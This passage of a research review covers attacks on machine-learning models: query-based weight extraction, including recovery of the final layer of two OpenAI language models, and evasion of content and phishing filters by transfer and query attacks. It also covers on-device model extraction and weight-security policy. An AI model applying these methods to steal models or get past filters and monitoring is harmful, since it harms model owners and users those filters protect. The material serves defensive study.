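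According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), a 2020 method recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters but failed on deep networks. A 2024 attack on a network with 1.2 million parameters recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the sizes of the weights. The paper's own attack recovered complete networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, with a relative error below 0.04% on 73% of the input space.

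In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered trained networks using only the labels they output. The table gives approximate network sizes and query counts.

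| Network | Answers used | Parameters | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow digit classifier (2020) | Raw scores | 100,000 | 3 million | All |
| Reduced LeNet-5 | Raw scores | 11,000 | 211 million | All |
| LeNet-5 | Raw scores | 62,000 | 166 million | Convolutional layers and 93% of the next layer's weights |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 14,000 | 5 billion | All but rarely active neurons |
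| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels | 14,000 | 106 billion | All but rarely active neurons |

A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and far more layers. Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker can send any numbers as input and that the target calculates with 64-bit precision. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values per colour channel, so the attacker can't take the tiny steps needed to locate a kink exactly. Abad and colleagues improved recovery at 32-bit precision by using all the scores together, but rounding still causes serious errors at the lower precisions that many deployed systems use.

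Hiding the architecture gives little extra protection where these methods work. A convolutional filter takes input from only a small patch, so a recovered weight vector is zero outside that patch, and the shape of the non-zero part shows the filter's size. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, used such patterns to recover the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few additional queries.

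Queries can also reveal part of a much larger model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. That layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The resulting list of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however long it is, so an attacker who collects enough of these lists can work out h and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The attack did not reveal any other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to it.

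An attacker with physical access to a device can also use hardware side channels. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) inferred a network's architecture from its memory traffic, which raised the success rate of targeted attacks from at most 25.5% to 75.9%.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

The simplest defence is to return labels without scores. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, Square Attack used scores and needed an average of 73 queries, with a median of 11. DPAttack used only labels and, with a limit of 3,000 queries, needed an average of 180, with a median of 39. The tests used different sets of images, but attacking without scores seems to take two to four times as many queries. The difference was far larger when HopSkipJump was the best label-only attack available,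 so hiding scores now gives much less protection than it did then.

Hiding scores makes it harder to recover a model exactly, but does little to stop an attacker from training a copy. Using raw scores, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues needed about 370 million queries to attack the layers of an eight-layer network with 16 neurons per layer, assuming at each layer that they had already recovered the earlier ones. Using only labels, Ito and colleagues needed nearly 300 times as many queries for a network with six such layers. Papernot and colleagues, however, were able to train a copy using only labels from MetaMind.

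A limit on queries also affects the three kinds of attack very differently. Suppose a service allows each account 100 queries a day:

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on one picture, 66% success | Up to 100 | One day |
| Copy of MetaMind's digit classifier | 6,400 | 64 days |
| Weights of the four-layer network, from labels | 5 billion | About 146,000 years |

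Using more accounts would shorten all of these times, but no plausible number of accounts would make the last one practical. If the service charged a dollar per thousand queries, recovering those 14,000 parameters would cost more than $5 million, while attacking one picture would cost at most ten cents.

A query limit would have to be very low to stop attacks on single pictures. A version of DPAttack with its settings chosen in advance fooled the ResNet-50 on 20.5% of pictures within five queries and 37% within ten. Penalties can enforce a limit this low where a plain quota can't. Under the Meta rules described earlier, an attacker gets about seven attempts before the first restriction. If Meta's filter were as easy to fool as an undefended ResNet-50, perhaps a quarter of the attacker's pictures would get through by then.

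Owners can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries, such as a long run of nearly identical pictures. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that does this. Published detectors catch many standard attacks but have not reliably caught attackers who adapt to them, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues found with one of the best-known detectors. A strict detector also risks blocking honest users, who may upload several frames of one video or a burst of photographs.

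Chabanne and colleagues propose defending against exact recovery by adding small extra networks between the layers. Each passes on its input with only a little noise, but creates false kinks that the attacker must distinguish from the real ones. The model's answers stay nearly the same, so this defense shouldn't hinder an attacker who trains a copy or searches for an adversarial example.

### Where limits are practical

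Query limits work best when an attacker can't easily buy more attempts. At an airport face recognition gate, each traveller gets only one or two attempts, in front of staff, and receives no scores. A bank that checks identity documents can tie attempts to a verified person and lock the account after a few failures. In such settings, the attacker has to rely mostly on transfer attacks, and PubDef's assumption that the owner can limit queries is reasonable.

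Content filters on large platforms are an intermediate case. The platform can delay decisions and punish repeated violations, but new accounts are easy to get, and an attacker often needs only one picture to get through. Limiting queries therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, so the model itself also needs some robustness.

A public image-labelling service is the least able to limit queries or withhold scores. Its customers pay for each query, may send thousands of pictures a day and often want scores, while an attacker may need about 20 queries. The service can still make it impractical to recover its weights exactly, but keeping them secret won't stop someone from fooling it.

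## How secret the weights of deployed models are

Training a large image network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so companies often download a public one and adapt it. Even if the finished model never leaves their servers, most of its weights can be identical to the public model's. Other models run on customers' own phones and computers. In both cases, an attacker has more access to the model's weights than in most transfer experiments, which assume an unrelated surrogate.

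### Adapting a public network

The owner adapts a public network, or backbone, by replacing its last layer with one for their own classes and training that layer on their own pictures. They can leave the copied layers unchanged or retrain some or all of them.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, showed how to attack such a model without knowing its new layers. Let T(x) be the output of the last copied layer for picture x. To make x pass for another picture x_t, the attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

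‖T(x′) − T(x_t)‖, subject to d(x′, x) < P

where d measures the visible difference and P is the limit on it. If the two outputs matched exactly, the target would have to give both pictures the same label, whatever its later layers did. In practice, a close match is often enough.

The researchers built four models, each by the method that gave the best accuracy:

| Task | Layers copied unchanged | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
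|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | None | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The tasks and the limits on visible change also differed, so retraining may not explain the whole decline. Success also depended on the type of attack. When the researchers ran an ordinary C&W attack on the public networks, using those networks' original labels, fewer than 0.3% of the examples fooled the adapted models, so an owner who tested only that attack would have missed the danger.

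Retraining every layer doesn't always protect a model. The attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time on a model built by following a PyTorch tutorial, in which the whole network is retrained only briefly and at a low learning rate. That model had only two labels, ants and bees, so any error gave the attacker's chosen label. More thorough retraining needs more data than many owners have. With 90 pictures of each person, the face model was 98.6% accurate when only its last layer was trained, but 75.9% accurate when all its layers were trained.

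The attacker also has to know which public network the owner started from, and a few queries can reveal it. If only the last layer is new, the model computes W · T(x) + b, where T(x) is the output of the earlier layers for picture x, and W and b are the last layer's weights. The attacker uses a candidate network to make a picture for which T(x) is close to zero. A model built on that candidate then returns little more than b, so it gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. Wang, Yao and colleagues made ten such pictures for each of seven candidates and identified the origin of all seven models they tested. The method requires access to the model's scores for each class, and it fails if the owner has retrained more layers.

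*Headless Horseman* (2020) assumed that the attacker knows the backbone's weights but doesn't even know the target's classes. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase may have had little to do with the known weights.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. Both networks in a pair came from the same backbone, but the surrogate could differ from the target in its training images, in its number of new layers, or in whether its backbone had been retrained. A mismatch in retraining reduced transfer the most, followed by one in training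 images, and the number of new layers mattered least.

Their simplest attack used none of this information. It ran PGD on the backbone B alone, to maximise

1 − cos( B(x′), B(x) )

so that the altered picture's features pointed in a different direction from the original's. This worked better than almost all the surrogates. For one ResNet-50 backbone, it did at least as well as surrogates trained in the same way as the target except for the batch size. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that it beat a strong query attack, but they allowed that attack, Square Attack, only ten queries per picture, far below its usual average.

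### Shared pretraining across architectures

A ResNet and a transformer can't have the same weights, but they can have learned from the same pictures before their owners adapted them. Mamede and colleagues designed their test of 60 deepfake detectors to measure the effect of this. They combined six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. They then compared pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, while holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate:

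| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | C&W variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Under the C&W variant, shared pretraining mattered more than a shared architecture. This attack averages over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of each picture. The averaging may make it rely less on the fine details of one architecture and more on patterns learned from the data, but the researchers did not test this explanation by measuring features or gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so the effect of the random starting weights is unknown.

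Keeping both the architecture and the training images secret gives a model some protection. When the researchers allowed all 59 other detectors as surrogates, at least one example from either attack succeeded for 96.4% of the images. This upper bound fell to the 64.5% reported earlier when they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated images.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope slides of lymph nodes. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, some starting from ImageNet weights and some from random ones, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD at a budget of about 2.6/255. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC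 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means the model ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. These are the averages when the surrogate and target had different architectures:

| Images | Both pretrained: before attack | After | Neither pretrained: before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
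| Lymph-node slides | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Pretraining improved performance most on the eye photographs, where it also increased transfer most. On the slides, it did not improve performance, and attacks transferred slightly better without it. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of its ImageNet features when they are useful for the new task. Three tasks are too few to establish this, but it fits the explanation that attacks transfer because networks share features.

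A mismatch in pretraining protected the eye model well. When the target was pretrained and the surrogate was not, the attack lowered the target's AUC only from 0.94 to 0.86. However, ImageNet pretraining is so common in medical imaging that an attacker would probably try a pretrained surrogate first.

Private training data also lowered transfer. For networks that had not been pretrained, the researchers trained the surrogate on a separate, similarly sized set of images. When the networks had the same architecture, this raised the AUC after attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for eye photographs and from 0.41 to 0.67 for slides. When the architectures differed, separate data made a clear difference only for eye photographs. Separate data gave almost no protection in Carlini and Wagner's test on handwritten digits, but that attack made much larger changes to the images.

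Keeping training data private protected a model much less when its owner had little data and relied on pretraining. In one test, the targets were trained on about 3,900 eye photographs. The surrogates had another architecture and were trained on a different set of photographs ten times as large. The attack lowered the AUC of pretrained targets from 0.88 to 0.45. The AUC of targets trained from scratch fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but they were hardly usable before the attack.

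### What has to stay secret besides the weights

An owner who relies on secrecy therefore also has to conceal the training images, which network they started from and how they adapted it. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of medical systems withhold the architecture, the starting weights and identifying details of the training data, but still publish how they tested the system so that others can judge its safety. The researchers also suggest using unusual designs and private data where these don't reduce accuracy too much, but only alongside other defences.

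Hiding which popular backbone a model uses gives little protection, because there are few candidates and an attacker can prepare an example for each. Changing the copied layers is more reliable than hiding where they came from. Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained their face model so that the outputs of its inner layers differed more from the public network's. The attack's success rate at producing a chosen label fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, and the queries no longer revealed the model's origin, but accuracy dropped by about three percentage points. The attack still caused some error 91.5% of the time, compared with 100% before. The retraining therefore made it much harder to impersonate a particular person, but only slightly harder to avoid being recognised.

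### Transfer to commercial services

Large image services are closer to the usual laboratory assumption, because outsiders know neither the architecture nor the training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogate models, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they made adversarial examples from 200 pictures. They trained the object-recognition surrogates on only about 5,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, although some started from public ImageNet weights.

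Deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult, because the services return several labels from vocabularies of their own. A picture of a baseball may come back as "sports" and "sphere". The researchers listed acceptable labels for each class and ignored labels with low confidence, using a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. They counted an error if no acceptable label remained. Separately, they counted a match if the surrogate's wrong label appeared, even if the right one did too. These were the average rates for objects with ResNet surrogates:

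| Service | Error | Match with the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The error rates include pictures that a service would have got wrong without any attack. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, which Mao and colleagues warn against. For gender classification, which Google did not offer, average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

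An attacker who picked a setting at random would get these rates on average, and a better choice can raise the rate a lot. Mao and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to their results for VGG surrogates, and its terms for VGG-16 and FGSM add up to an error rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon. None of the nine attacks used momentum, random resizing or several surrogates at once, so a skilled attacker could probably have done better.

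Another of their tests suggests that much of this success came simply from damage to the images. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, or about 25/255 if values run from 0 to 1, and repeated this until the result fooled a surrogate. Although this method used no gradients, the images caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, all higher than the averages in the table. Across the attacks, the total size of the change also predicted errors much better than the largest change to any one pixel.

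Several results differed from those of laboratory studies:

| Laboratory result | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | No architecture was consistently best |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | For objects, ResNet depth made no clear difference, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| A higher confidence setting makes C&W examples transfer | Raising it often did not help |
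| Chosen wrong labels almost never transfer | Wrong labels matched 2.9% to 10.0% of the time |

Some of these contradictions are weaker than they look. Demontis and colleagues measured simplicity by the smoothness of the loss, whereas Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers. A "match" is also easier to achieve than a conventional targeted success, because the answer can still include the correct label and the attacker need not have chosen the surrogate's wrong label in advance. The confidence result is more informative. The gap between probabilities predicted success better than the gap between logits, which can grow just because a network's outputs are on a larger scale.

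Pretraining had little effect here, lowering the error rate on objects and raising the match rate by about 2 points each. This doesn't contradict the medical results, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the services' networks had anything in common with the public ones.

One laboratory pattern also held for the services: one-step FGSM transferred better than PGD, and C&W transferred poorly. But transfer rates matter less for an attacker who can send queries, as the 2026 tests of four commercial services showed.

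### Models on users' devices

A model that runs on a customer's device has to be present there in a usable form. The owner can encrypt or disguise the weights, but a determined customer may be able to recover them because they control the machine.

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had more than a billion users. The filter was not a neural network but a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence:

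L = Σ wᵢvᵢ, score = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

Each of the classifier's 2,130 rules had a weight and a value that depended on features of the page, such as its address or the words on it. A score of 0.5 or more marked the page as suspicious. Google had disguised the features by hashing them, which replaces each with a code that is hard to reverse. But anyone can hash likely words and compare the codes. Liang and colleagues identified 81% of the features this way within a dozen or so hours, which gave them the full content of 85% of the rules.

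They then altered 100 real phishing pages, either adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it, and all 100 got past the filter. Triggering a single rule can be enough. For example, one of the real rules had a weight of about −1.27. If a page has L = 1, and so a score of 0.73, triggering that rule in full lowers L to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, and the page passes.

Google also had a phishing classifier on its servers and kept that classifier's details secret. But the browser contacted the servers only about pages that its own public model had marked as suspicious, so a page that fooled the public model also avoided the secret one.

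Google later added a convolutional network that examines a small screenshot of each page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, recovered this network from the browser too. It was stored in a compact format that can't compute gradients, so they rebuilt it in one that can. They then altered 135 real phishing pages that the network had caught, in ways that users would find hard to notice, and the network missed all 135. The compact format had only masked the gradients, much like the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

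The 2016 method also still worked on the older filter seven years after it was published. Miao and colleagues found that two simple defences restored detection of most of the altered pages, so the owner had options other than secrecy.

In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that its researchers had gained full control of the driving computer in a Tesla Model S and studied its vision system from the inside. They triggered the automatic wipers by showing the camera a specially made image. They also used three small stickers on the road to make the car detect a false lane and steer towards oncoming traffic. Tesla had already fixed the flaw that gave them access. It dismissed the road test as unrealistic because a driver can take over at any time.

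Apple's NeuralHash shows how a company can combine an exposed model with a secret one. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its servers. NeuralHash, a neural network, would turn each photograph into a short code and the phone would compare that code with a list. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from software Apple had already released. Others soon produced different pictures with the same code, which could in principle make an innocent picture look like a match.

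Apple replied that this was not the final version and that its servers would run a second, secret check on any matches. The design therefore relied on adversarial examples made for the public network not transferring to the secret one. Nobody tested this in service, because Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Most of the criticism had concerned privacy and surveillance, so the extraction was probably not the main reason Apple abandoned the plan.

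### Other reasons for guarding weights

Owners also have reasons to protect weights that are unrelated to adversarial examples. Producing weights can take years of data collection and expensive computing, and a thief gets the benefit of both by copying a file. Weights can also reveal information about the training data, which is a privacy risk when those data are faces or medical scans.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes model extraction as a privacy attack in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the attacker obtains confidential information about the model. NIST adds that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who knows the weights and architecture can mount stronger white-box attacks.

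The policy debate on weight security is mostly about the theft and misuse of models, not about attempts to fool them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful general-purpose model can run it without the owner's monitoring and train away its safeguards.

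Also in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported on powerful models with published weights. It compared the risk of misuse with benefits such as wider research and competition, and advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict publication at that time. Once a developer publishes weights, it can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

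These reasons can favor a different decision than robustness does. A company that adds one private layer to a public backbone may lose little if the layer is stolen, yet an attacker can fool its model without stealing anything. If a company has spent heavily on a robust classifier, publishing the weights might make the classifier only slightly easier to fool but would give competitors the product.
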